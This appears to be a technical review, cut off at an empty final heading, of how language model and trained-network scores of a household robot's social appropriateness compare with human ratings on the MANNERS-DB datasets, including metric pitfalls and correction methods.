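# Correcting Language Model Scores Toward Human Judgements in Socially Sensitive Robot Decisions

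## Scoring whether a robot's action is socially appropriate

A robot that works around people needs to estimate how they will view its actions. Researchers in human-robot interaction often treat this as a scoring task, in which each action the robot could take next in a given scene receives an appropriateness score, usually from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Most earlier work on robot manners concerned movement, such as how close a robot may come to a person. In *Mind Your Manners!*, Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2022) presented what they believed to be the first study of robot manners in household actions such as vacuuming or serving food.

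A robot at a party is about to carry warm food through a living room where guests are standing close together and a child and a dog are wandering between them. One guest would like the food, but the child's father would rather the robot stayed in the kitchen until the room is less crowded. They disagree even though neither has misread the scene. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar scene as an illustration, and *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) uses warm food at a gathering as an example of one person's concern for safety conflicting with another's wish for comfort.

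For each candidate action, the robot can go ahead, hold back, or ask. A crude rule would be to go ahead when the score is high, hold back when it is low, and ask in between. The cut-offs depend on how bad a mistake would be, since spilling hot soup on a child is much worse than offering someone an unwanted drink. Zhang and Soh (2023) needed a single cut-off in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, and counted an action as acceptable if most people had rated it 3 or more. However, asking is far more useful when people disagree, and an average of 3 can mean either that everyone rated the action 3 or that half rated it 1 and half rated it 5.

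### Where the score can come from

One way to score an action is to ask a language model. The robot's software describes the scene in words, names the action, and takes the model's answer as the score. The *starting score* is the model's score before any human data has adjusted it. It requires no human effort and depends on what the model learned about such scenes from its training text.

Scores can also come from people. Researchers show scenes to raters, collect their scores (human ratings), and fit a predictor that maps facts about a scene to the ratings. This method, called *direct training*, uses no language model scores, so the predictor learns only from the rated scenes.

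*Correction* is any procedure that moves the starting score toward human ratings. Some corrections learn from the ratings alone, while others, such as GRACE, also use the reasons raters gave. Papers often call the starting score a "prior", but in statistics that word has a stricter meaning, which is a probability distribution held before seeing the data.

A mixture should therefore be compared with both the raw language model and a model trained directly on the same human ratings. The mixture nearly always beats the raw model easily, because only the mixture has been fitted to human ratings. If it doesn't also beat direct training, the improvement came from the ratings, and the language model added no measurable benefit.

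### MANNERS-DB and MANNERS-DB+

Most of the evidence comes from one set of pictures. Tjomsland and colleagues built MANNERS-DB in Unity, a game engine, because it would have been hard to stage controlled combinations of people, pets and music in a real room. A script placed figures in a furnished living room with Pepper, a humanoid robot on a wheeled base. It drew the number of people, their positions and the directions they faced evenly across set ranges. A scene could include up to nine people, up to two children, an animal, a group standing in a ring, and music. The script produced 1,000 scenes, and the experiments use 750 of them.

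Each scene comes with eight actions. In some scenes the robot acts inside a circle drawn around it, and in others it acts along an arrow showing where it is heading. Seven actions appear in both kinds of scene: vacuuming, mopping, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or big objects. The eighth is picking things up in circle scenes and starting a conversation in arrow scenes.

The researchers recruited English-speaking raters through a crowdsourcing platform. The raters scored the actions from 1 to 5, typed their reasons into a text box, and answered whether the picture contained a child or an animal, a question meant to catch people who had not looked. One rater wrote about a room with nobody in it, "Can complete jobs but not provide services to others." Doğan and colleagues count one rater's set of scores for one scene as an annotation, and report 11,050 annotations for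 the 750 scenes, an average of 14.73 per scene.

The raters saw the picture, but the predictors in most of these experiments get a list of scene features. MANNERS-DB has 29, including how many people there are, how far away the three nearest stand, whether they face the robot, how wide the group is, and whether music is playing. A trained network takes the list as numbers. For a language model, Zhang and Soh turned it into sentences that give the number of people in the room and the radius of the group in metres. Neither the network nor the language model can use details that a rater noticed but the list omits.

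The ratings vary with the scene as one would hope. Among the actions along an arrow, vacuuming and carrying big objects become more acceptable as the distance to the nearest person grows, while the scores for carrying drinks and small objects start higher. But raters preferred the robot to start a conversation when it and the person were close and facing each other.

Individual raters agree much less than the averages suggest. Tjomsland and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between scenes rather than between raters. For a single rater, it is 0.34 for mopping within a circle and only 0.04 for carrying drinks along an arrow. Averaging over the 15 or so raters raises these to 0.86 and 0.35. The researchers suggest that carrying food and drinks is less intrusive and so harder to judge, which seems right. They also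 describe agreement in the dataset as high, based on a different statistic (Cronbach's alpha, 0.85 or more). That description is fair for averaged mopping scores but hard to accept for drinks, where the scores depended far more on who answered than on what the picture showed.

MANNERS-DB+, the larger successor, has 3,000 scenes, 1,000 each for Pepper, the small humanoid Nao and the two-armed PR2. Each scene has nine actions, which now include picking things up and starting a conversation. Three extra features record which robot is in the picture. Doğan and colleagues report 9,238 human annotators, whereas Ozbey and colleagues report 9,238 annotations by 444 people, about 21 each. Ozbey and colleagues' later count must be right, because 9,238 annotations over 3,000 scenes gives the 3.08 per scene that both papers report.

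The newer dataset has four times as many scenes but about a fifth as many raters per scene. If its raters agreed about as well as those for MANNERS-DB did, the standard formula for averaging raters would put the reliability of a three-person average at about 0.6 for mopping and 0.1 for drinks. The average scores for drinks would then be mostly noise, so even a good model could not predict them well.

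### Three measures of closeness

To compare sources of scores, researchers check each source's predictions against human scores over many scenes. They mostly use three measures, which can give very different results. Here $h_i$ are the human scores, $p_i$ are the predictions, $m_h$ and $m_p$ are their means, $s_h$ and $s_p$ are their standard deviations, and $s_{hp}$ is their covariance.

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the gap, in points on the rating scale. Lower is better.

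$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - h_i)^2}$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) measures whether predictions rise and fall in line with human scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the predictions' average or spread, so adding a point to every prediction leaves it unchanged.

$$\text{PCC} = \frac{s_{hp}}{s_h\, s_p}$$

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) also has a maximum of 1, but it falls when the predictions are too high or too low on average, or vary too little or too much.

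$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,s_{hp}}{s_h^2 + s_p^2 + (m_h - m_p)^2}$$

Suppose people score three actions 1, 3 and 5, and a predictor gives 3, 3.5 and 4. The predictions rise linearly with the human scores, so PCC is 1.00. But the predictions span one point of the scale while the human scores span four, and the mean prediction is half a point too high, so CCC is 0.43. The errors are 2, 0.5 and 1 points, which makes the RMSE 1.32.

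Whether that is a good predictor depends on how the robot uses it. A robot that only has to choose the best of the three actions will choose correctly every time, but one that goes ahead with anything scoring 3 or more will carry out the action that people called very inappropriate.

RMSE has a weakness of its own, which matters a good deal for the language model results. Squaring it gives

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = s_h^2 + s_p^2 + (m_h - m_p)^2 - 2\,s_{hp}$$

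A predictor that gives every scene the same score has zero spread $s_p$ and zero covariance with the human scores. If that score equals the human mean, the RMSE equals $s_h$, the spread of the human scores. Averages of several ratings tend to cluster toward the middle, which makes $s_h$ small, so the predictor can have a fairly low RMSE even though it ignores the scene. Its CCC is zero, and its PCC is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If its scores vary slightly around the middle for reasons unrelated to the scene, the PCC is near zero.

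A predictor that always gives the same score can have a lower RMSE than one that ranks the actions correctly. If the human scores are 2, 3 and 4, always answering 3 gives an RMSE of 0.82. Answering 3, 4 and 5 puts the actions in the right order but scores each one point too high, which gives an RMSE of 1.00.

In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked three small vision-language models (language models that also take images) to score pictures of home and office scenes without any training on human ratings. They compared these models with networks that had been trained on human ratings, including their own network, EDD, and DARE++, a general method for image models that must handle a series of new settings.

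| Predictor | Trained on ratings? | RMSE | PCC | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | no | 0.844 | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5B | no | 0.864 | −0.158 | −0.014 |
| DeepSeek-VL, 1.3B | no | 0.863 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| DARE++ | yes | 1.420 | 0.389 | 0.131 |
| EDD | yes | 0.783 | 0.552 | 0.375 |

The untrained models' RMSE is close to EDD's and much better than DARE++'s. But LLaVA's scores tended, if anything, to fall as people's scores rose. Karpinski and colleagues note the mismatch between a "moderately competitive" RMSE and weak correlation. These models are very small, so the table is more useful for understanding the measures than for predicting how a large 2026 model would score the same pictures.

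Doğan and colleagues had found a milder case in 2024, when they tested five language models on text descriptions of MANNERS-DB+ scenes. Google's Flan-T5 had the lowest RMSE, 1.30, and a CCC of 0.08. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a slightly worse RMSE, 1.37, but followed people's judgements more closely, with a CCC of 0.23. Choosing by RMSE alone would have favoured Flan-T5.

RMSEs from different papers can also be misleading to compare, because some studies test predictions against the average rating for a scene and others against each person's own rating. If two raters give 2 and 4, a prediction of 3 has an RMSE of 0 against their average and 1 against their individual ratings. Karpinski and colleagues average the three or so ratings per picture, while Ozbey and colleagues keep individual ratings separate. An RMSE of 0.8 from the first study and 1.1 from the second would therefore not show which method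 was better.

### Pictures of rooms, and people outside them

Every score in MANNERS-DB and MANNERS-DB+ comes from a person looking at a still image of a simulated room. Zhang and Soh note that the raters are "not actually part of the environment", and assume, based on earlier work, that outsiders can make sound judgements about how people in a scene would feel. That may hold for vacuuming beside someone asleep on a sofa, but it is less obvious for actions where the judgement depends on how it feels to have a robot close by.

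One result in the data gives some reason for doubt. Tjomsland and colleagues found that starting a conversation scored highest when the robot stood in the closest zone around a person, normally reserved for partners and family, and that scores fell steadily with distance. Based on earlier research into the distances people prefer from robots, they had expected a low score in that zone and a peak a little further out. They call the finding surprising and do not explain it. Raters may be less bothered by a robot standing close to a cartoon figure than by one standing close to them, but the dataset has no ratings from people in the room with a robot to test this.

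A still image also doesn't show what happened before or what will happen after. Doğan and colleagues open with a robot that can work out that it should not vacuum during a party but is unsure whether to do it before the guests come or after they leave. These pictures don't help answer that question. A rater also can't tell who lives in the house or whether someone asked for the food.

The script that built the scenes sampled evenly across the ranges, which covers unusual arrangements well, but the resulting mix may not resemble what happens in any real household. About one MANNERS-DB scene in ten has no people in it, and about one in ten has music. The average error across these scenes is therefore a poor guide to how often a robot would make mistakes in a particular home, where the same few situations keep recurring.

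The earlier scenes are all set in the same living room. Karpinski and colleagues add 3,000 simulated office scenes across five kinds of space, because a group that would welcome conversation at home may be in a meeting at work. Like Tjomsland and colleagues before them, they leave testing on real images to later research.

Some ratings come from people who were present with the robot, but only on a small scale. For the dataset *Detecting Perceived Appropriateness of a Robot's Social Positioning Behavior from Non-Verbal Cues*, researchers had a real robot repeatedly approach 30 people to deliver a spoken message, varied the distance and background noise, and tracked how the participants moved. The data come from the people the robot approached, but they cover only one action, and 30 people are too few to train a predictor for the many other actions a robot might take in a home.

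## Training a model on human ratings alone

Researchers have trained models directly on MANNERS-DB since the dataset was introduced. Tjomsland and colleagues released a first version of their study in 2020, with a Bayesian neural network trained on the ratings. The 2022 version compares that network with an ordinary one of the same design.

### From scene features to scores

Both networks take the 29 scene features as numbers. When a feature doesn't apply, the researchers fill in a placeholder, so in an empty room the distance to the nearest person is 50. The numbers pass through one hidden layer of 800 units to 32 outputs, two for each of 16 actions. The researchers count the eight actions inside a circle and the eight along an arrow separately. For each action, one output is the predicted score $\hat{y}$ and the other is a variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$, which estimates how widely ratings will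 scatter around that score.

Raters never state a variance, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. For a human rating $y$, Tjomsland and colleagues train the network to minimise

$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat{\sigma}^2$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong score but increases the second term. The total is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. If half the raters rate an action 1 and half rate it 5, the best score is 3. Every rating is then two points away, so the best variance is 4. If everyone rates it 3, the variance shrinks toward zero.

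An ordinary network has a single number, or weight, for each connection between units. In the Bayesian network, each weight is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The loss also includes a penalty that grows as these curves move away from a distribution the researchers chose before training. That distribution is a prior in the strict sense, but it is over weights and contains no information about manners.

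To score a scene, the software draws a value for every weight, runs the scene through the network, and repeats this 100 times with new draws. The researchers then split the total uncertainty into two parts, using a method from Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* With $T$ runs, the formula is

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{\sigma}_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

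Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the 100 predicted scores, and it should be high when the network was trained on few similar scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average predicted variance, and it should be high when raters disagree. Suppose half the runs predict 2 and half predict 4, each with a variance of 0.2. The epistemic part is 1 and the aleatoric part is 0.2, so people probably agree about this scene but the network can't predict their rating. If every run predicts 3 with a variance of 1.5, the runs agree on the average rating but people are split around it. More ratings would help in the first case, but in the second the robot would do better to ask the people in the room.

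### How well the predictions fit

The researchers trained the networks on 650 scenes, with 9,584 individual sets of ratings, and tested them on 100 others. The ordinary network had an RMSE of 0.463 and the Bayesian one 0.480. These errors are so small that the predictions must have been compared with average ratings. When Doğan and colleagues trained the ordinary network on MANNERS-DB+ and compared its predictions with individual ratings, its RMSE was 1.21.

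Tjomsland and colleagues call their precision satisfactory, but they don't report correlations or the error from guessing the same score for every scene. The intraclass correlations allow a rough estimate of that error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which would be ordinary on a five-point scale, average scores would vary between scenes by about 0.74 points for mopping inside a circle and 0.39 for carrying drinks along an arrow. The ordinary network's errors on these two actions were 0.52 and 0.43, so it probably learned a good deal about mopping but may have done no better than a constant guess on carrying drinks.

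Distances correlated most strongly with the ratings, especially for vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. Seven of the eight actions scored higher when the robot was further from a group and lower when it stood inside one, while starting a conversation showed the opposite pattern. Those seven actions also scored best when neither the robot nor the nearest person faced the other. The number of people mattered little except for vacuuming and mopping. In the 2020 version, Tjomsland and colleagues add that ratings for starting a conversation depended strongly on whether the robot faced the group. These are all correlations in the ratings, and the researchers didn't remove features one at a time to see which ones the networks needed.

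In one test scene, a small group stood close around the robot. Raters thought carrying warm food was less appropriate there than carrying cold food or drinks, but the networks didn't predict this difference. The networks received the group's radius and distance as inputs but hadn't learned that these mattered more for warm food.

### Disagreement and lack of data are hard to separate

There is little evidence that the Bayesian network can separate its two kinds of uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, the researchers show four scenes, and the two with rarer contexts had the higher values. They also report that the network was uncertain about 89% of its inaccurate predictions, and that 80% of its certain predictions were accurate. These figures imply that it was uncertain about at least 60% of its predictions, so a robot that asked for help whenever its network was uncertain would ask very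 often.

The aleatoric part of the predicted uncertainty did not capture disagreement in the original ratings. Tjomsland and colleagues attribute this to the raters largely agreeing, though they did not agree on food and drinks. They then replaced the ratings for seven of the eight actions with 1 in half the dataset and 5 in the other half. In the example they give, the predicted variance followed the altered ratings. But a network could pass this test by learning a fixed variance for each action, so the test doesn't measure whether it can identify the scenes in which people disagree, which a robot carrying warm food needs to do.

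Later research suggests that the problem is general. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric estimates did. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) that a model's systematic errors inflate its estimate of noise in the data. For example, if every rater gave warm food a 2 and the network always predicted 4, the loss above would be lowest at a variance of 4, even though the raters agreed completely.

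Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on partly synthetic data for which they could calculate the correct uncertainty (*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*). Most of the methods missed the predictor's own bias, so a model too simple for its task can be wrong and still have low epistemic uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) offers one remedy, which is to train the epistemic estimate on prediction error and the aleatoric estimate on ambiguity in the labels. It reports much less overlap between the two estimates on five benchmarks. MANNERS-DB would suit this approach because it has about 15 raters per scene, enough to measure disagreement directly.

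### Learning actions one after another

If developers train a household robot's network only on a newly added action, the training can overwrite what the network learned about earlier actions. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual learning* is the study of how to add new knowledge without this loss.

Tjomsland and colleagues adapt a rule from Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks*. The rule treats a weight as important if its standard deviation is small, because the earlier data have pinned it down. Training multiplies the normal step size $\eta$ for the mean of weight $i$ by that weight's standard deviation:

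$$\eta_{\mu_i} = \sigma_i\,\eta$$

A weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes a tenth as fast as one with a standard deviation of 0.1, so training on new actions mostly changes the weights that were still uncertain after training on earlier ones.

To test the rule, the researchers trained both kinds of network on all the actions together, then in two stages, then on one action at a time. The ordinary network had no protection against forgetting. The researchers report average RMSEs.

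| Training order | Ordinary network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 actions together | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| Circle actions, then arrow actions | 0.600 | 0.530 |
| One action at a time | 0.968 | 0.630 |

Two of these averages don't match the errors printed for the individual actions, which average 0.45 rather than 0.480 and 0.93 rather than 0.968. Using 0.45 would reverse the order of the top row, so the ordinary network's small lead there is unreliable.

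The forgetting is clearer in the results for individual actions. After the second stage, the ordinary network's average error on the circle actions was 0.71, compared with 0.45 when it learned everything together. Its error on the arrow actions hardly changed. The Bayesian network's error on the circle actions was 0.54 after the second stage, compared with 0.41 when it learned everything together. The rule may well have helped, but the researchers didn't train a Bayesian network in stages without it, so some of the advantage could come from the Bayesian design. Training on one action at a time gave each network only an eighth as many samples per action, which accounts for some of the higher error in the last row.

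### A home and five office spaces

Karpinski and colleagues instead keep the actions the same and move the robot to new rooms. Their network, EDD, trains on images of a home, then two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. They use only scenes with the Pepper robot, 1,000 from the home and 200 from each office space.

EDD first makes two versions of each image, using a segmentation model to find the people, pets and robots. One version shows only their silhouettes on a blank background. The other shows the room with boxes covering them, plus ten decoy boxes so that the covered areas don't reveal where everyone is. A separate image network processes each version, and a final network combines the results into scores for nine actions. To limit forgetting, EDD keeps 60 images from earlier rooms and mixes them into later training.

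The researchers evaluated EDD with five-fold cross-validation, training it five times and testing each time on a different fifth of the images. Its RMSE of 0.78 was close to the 0.84 of zero-shot Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but its PCC was higher (0.55 against 0.22), as was its CCC (0.38 against 0.04).

Dividing CCC by PCC helps explain the pattern, because it cancels the covariance and leaves only differences in average and spread:

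$$\frac{\text{CCC}}{\text{PCC}} = \frac{2\,s_h\,s_p}{s_h^2+s_p^2+(m_h-m_p)^2}$$

The result is 1 when predictions have the same average and spread as the human scores. It is about 0.68 for EDD and 0.19 for Qwen. If Qwen's average was right, its scores varied only about a tenth as much as people's. This is a rough estimate, since the published figures are averages over rooms and test runs, but it suggests that Qwen gave nearly the same score to everything, with an error close to that of a constant guess. The small variation in its scores was only weakly related to people's judgements. Stretching the scores to the right spread wouldn't close the gap, because CCC can't exceed a positive PCC, which for Qwen is 0.22.

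Karpinski and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that such models cannot capture social appropriateness on their own. Their evidence for that comes from models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and doesn't cover frontier models.

EDD's lead over other trained networks also needs careful interpretation. One of them, FedLGR, had an RMSE of 2.09 after the researchers adapted it to the six rooms. That makes it a very weak baseline, because always answering 3 can't produce an error above 2 on this scale. The researchers' own simpler network, which processes the whole image without splitting it, is a better comparison. It reached an RMSE of 0.79, a PCC of 0.53 and a CCC of 0.36, and its differences from EDD are well within the variation between test runs. Nearly all of EDD's advantage over Qwen therefore comes from training on ratings rather than from splitting the image. On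 the researchers' hardware, the simpler network took under a tenth of a second per image, while the full EDD process took 7.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on segmentation.

### What direct training costs

Each new setting needs new ratings. At about three raters per image, the 1,000 office scenes in the EDD study took around 3,000 sets of nine scores. Every test image came from a room the network had trained on, so the results don't show how well EDD would do in a kitchen that nobody had rated.

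Training can fail badly when there are too few ratings. In *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning*, Churamani, Checker and colleagues (2024) divided about 750 MANNERS-DB training images among ten simulated robots, which learned in two stages and shared parts of their networks. Four of the methods ended with an RMSE of about 3, which fell to between 0.66 and 0.93 when the researchers added flipped and rotated copies of the images. Other methods avoided such large errors with the original images alone, so the shortage was most damaging when each robot had to train its final layers by itself.

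Forgetting was a smaller problem in the EDD study. After training on later rooms, error on earlier rooms rose by an average of 0.08 points without the stored images and 0.02 points with them. Training on all six rooms at once prevents forgetting, but the correlation with human scores still reached only 0.57 for EDD and 0.58 for the simpler network. Some of the remaining gap must come from noise in the human scores, since each is an average of three ratings.

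Actions that nobody has rated are a harder problem, because these networks have an output for each action but no description of it. If a robot learns to water plants, its developers have to add an output, and its value is arbitrary until someone supplies ratings. When Tjomsland and colleagues trained on one action at a time, the error on actions not yet trained changed as the network learned the others, and for one action it rose until that action's training began. A language model can at least use what it has learned about watering plants, because the prompt names the action.

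## Asking a language model for the score without human ratings

Zhang and Soh scored the actions in MANNERS-DB with two language models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's smaller, open FLAN-T5-XXL. They used both models *zero-shot*, so the prompts contained no rated examples. Both models are now obsolete, but GRACE gets its starting scores in the same way.

### From five probabilities to one score

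The prompt gives the model the same information about the experiment that human raters received and describes the scene in sentences. It then asks about one action, for example whether it is socially appropriate for the robot to vacuum in the direction it is facing. The possible answers run from A, "very inappropriate", to E, "very appropriate". Scoring eight possible actions takes eight prompts for each scene.

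A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Zhang and Soh gave each answer a one-letter label so that the model could give any answer in a single token. If it wrote the answers in full, shorter ones would have an unfair advantage, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. The models produced something other than the five letters in fewer than 3% of cases, and the researchers counted these as errors.

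Doğan and colleagues, who reuse Zhang and Soh's code, describe how the probabilities become a score. If $p_k$ is the probability of the answer worth $k$ points, the starting score is

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

The five probabilities have to add up to 1, but the model always assigns a little probability to other tokens, so the software can rescale the five first. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), which uses the same formula to score recommendations, also checks before rescaling that the five probabilities add up to more than 0.9. A lower total would suggest that the model hadn't understood the question.

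Suppose the probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. Then

$$\hat{s} = 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.80 + 1.00 = 3.65$$

Taking only the most likely answer would give 4. The weighted average is more sensitive, because two scenes whose most likely answer is 4 can still get different scores.

However, the average doesn't show how the probability was spread. A model that put 0.34 on "very inappropriate" and 0.66 on "very appropriate" would also average about 3.65, but with a 34% chance of the worst possible score, compared with a 15% chance of a 1 or 2 in the first case.

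It's less clear that the spread of a model's probabilities reflects how much people disagree. Zhang and Soh compared the models' probabilities with the share of raters who chose each score. The probabilities from text-davinci-003 were too concentrated, while those from FLAN-T5 were too spread out. FLAN-T5 was still closer to the human distribution overall, and the Bayesian network trained on ratings was closer than either. Newer models' answers may also vary too little, since *InterSocialBench* (2026) reports that they choose from a narrower range of robot actions than people do.

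Developers don't always let users see the probabilities. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) handled such cases by asking the model ten times and counting the answers. These counts are a rough substitute for the probabilities. In the example above, ten samples would miss the 5% answer about 60% of the time, and the average would typically be off by about a third of a point.

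Models that reason before answering create another problem. Once a model has written that the room is crowded and the robot should wait, it gives nearly all the probability to low scores, even if its reasoning on another run would have led to a high score. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) therefore recommends sampling several complete answers, each with its own reasoning, and counting the final scores.

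### How the two models did on MANNERS-DB

Zhang and Soh tested the models on 800 combinations of scene and action, and compared the models with a Bayesian network trained on human ratings. The figures are root-mean-square errors (RMSEs).

| Predictor | Circle actions | Arrow actions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.787 | 0.695 | 0.737 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.739 |
| Network trained on ratings | 0.876 | 0.664 | 0.764 |

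The researchers concluded that the language models performed about as well as purpose-built models. This was a striking result in 2023 because the prompts contained no ratings, although the dataset was public and could have been in the models' training text.

But the trained network was a weak baseline. Its name, BNN-16CL, suggests that it learned the 16 actions one at a time. In tests by Tjomsland and colleagues, training this way gave an RMSE of 0.630, while training on all the actions together gave 0.480. Zhang and Soh think their figure for the network may be worse because they used different test scenes. Even so, the network trained on all the actions together would have been a fairer comparison, and it would probably have outperformed both language models by a wide margin.

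Zhang and Soh also checked how often the models agreed with the majority of raters on whether an action was acceptable. Overall, text-davinci-003 agreed 73% of the time, about as often as the average individual rater. For each action, they report the model's precision (the share of scenes it approved that most people also approved) and recall (the share of scenes most people approved that the model also approved). With 100 test scenes, these figures give the number of scenes the majority accepted. The last column below uses those counts to show how well a rule would do if it always gave the more common human verdict for that action.

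| Action | text-davinci-003 | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Mopping | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Carrying warm food | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Carrying cold food | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Carrying drinks | 0.94 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Carrying small objects | 0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Carrying big objects | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Picking things up | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Starting a conversation | 0.66 | 0.79 |

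The model scored 0.94 for carrying drinks, but always saying yes would have scored slightly higher, because people accepted drinks in almost every scene. Across all the actions, giving each action its usual verdict in every scene agrees with the majority about 79% of the time, compared with 73% for the model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because finding the usual verdict requires human ratings. But it shows that the model's agreement with people came mostly from knowing which actions are usually fine. Carrying big objects was the only action for which the model clearly gained from the details of the scene.

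The errors also went in different directions. The model approved mopping in 92 of the 100 scenes, while most people approved it in 44. The model rejected carrying cold food in 29 scenes, and most people accepted it in all 29.

Zhang and Soh looked at 89 failures on vacuuming and mopping, the two most intrusive actions. In 56 of them, the robot plainly entered someone's personal space but the model had called the action appropriate. They then asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anybody's personal space, and both answered wrongly in all 56 cases.

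Asking text-davinci-003 to reason step by step fixed only 15 of the 56. In one failed attempt, the model correctly stated that the nearest person was 0.53 metres away and that the working area was 2 metres, but concluded that the robot wouldn't intrude, even though those distances put the person inside the working area.

### Which of these errors a correction could repair

Some of these errors are easy to fix with human ratings. If the model usually scores mopping a point too high, a correction can learn to subtract a point. It can also learn to raise the scores for cold food. Fairly few ratings would be enough, because the same adjustment applies to every scene.

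The personal-space errors are harder to correct. Suppose the model gives mopping a 4 in two scenes. In one, a person is half a metre from the robot, and people rate the action 2. In the other, the nearest person is five metres away, and people rate it 4. A correction that uses only the mopping score must return the same number for both scenes. The best single number is 3, which is a point off in each scene.

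More generally, let $s$ be the starting score, $h$ the human score and $f$ any correction that uses only $s$. The average squared error can't fall below the variance in human scores among scenes with the same starting score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h - f(s))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(h \mid s)\big]$$

More ratings help the correction get closer to this limit but don't lower it. The correction needs more information to tell the two scenes apart, such as the distance to the nearest person or a rater's explanation that the robot is too close. The model's scores for other actions might also help, if at least some of them are lower when people are nearby.

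In the 0.53-metre example, the robot's software had put the distance in the prompt itself, so a single comparison in ordinary code would have caught the mistake. Developers could also give the correction all the scene features, but then it could learn everything a directly trained network learns, even without the language model's score.

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the missing information. In another of Zhang and Soh's experiments, 65 people watched videos of a robot arm passing kitchen utensils and decided each time whether to let it. The language model predicted that someone who wouldn't let the robot pass an egg whisk wouldn't let it pass a knife either. Five participants refused the whisk and then accepted the knife. They explained that the knife's handle was like that of the spatula, which the robot had already passed successfully. The model's prediction didn't take handle shape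 into account, so no adjustment to its output could have predicted these choices.

The wording of the prompt can also change the starting score. On a separate dataset about trust in robots, FLAN-T5 tended to copy the trust rating a participant had given before watching the robot work. Zhang and Soh suspected that the prompt's layout contributed to this, and rewording the prompt reduced the average error from 0.211 to 0.165. The same change made almost no difference to text-davinci-003. A correction trained on one prompt's scores may therefore work badly after someone rewrites the prompt or switches models.

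### Models that rate robots more highly than people do

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three earlier studies with five language models in place of the participants. GPT-4 performed by far the best.

In the first study, people had watched 16 videos of a robot, many of which showed it making a mistake or breaking a social rule. They rated whether it should apologise, explain itself, ask for help, say what was happening, say what it would do next, or carry on without comment. GPT-4 gave its own ratings based on descriptions of the videos. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, averaged 0.82 between GPT-4's ratings and people's. In the second study, people had judged how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, and the correlation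 with GPT-4's ratings was 0.83.

The third study tested whether people judge the same behaviour differently when a robot does it instead of a human. GPT-4 predicted these differences moderately well for intentionality (0.64) but poorly for desirability (0.20) and surprise (0.03), because it tended to give the same score whether a human or a robot was acting. If a model scores a household robot starting a conversation as it would score a guest doing so, the score could be wrong in the cases where people feel differently about robots.

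GPT-4 also gave higher ratings than people did. It rated two of the robot's options, saying what was happening and saying what it would do next, 1.8 points higher on average on a five-point scale. It rated the desirability of robots' behaviour 1.3 points higher on a scale from −5 to 5. One behaviour it overrated was a robot knocking out a fleeing burglar while opening a door.

A correction could deal with much of this, but subtracting a constant wouldn't be ideal. For those two options, GPT-4 gave a 5 in situations where people also thought the information was very relevant, and a 4 in many others that people rated between 1 and 3, so a correction should lower the 4s a lot and leave the 5s mostly alone.

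Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average correlations here by 0.12 to 0.24. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that such ratings depend on intuition and preference, so the model has no chain of logic to follow. That seems plausible, and reasoning did help a little on the personal-space questions, which have a right answer.

They also showed frames from the 16 videos to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It described only half of the videos correctly, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings. In one video, it missed that the robot drove so close to people that they had to step aside. A model with good social judgement can still give a bad score if it misidentifies what is happening in the room.

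### Predicting everyday norms in 2025 and 2026

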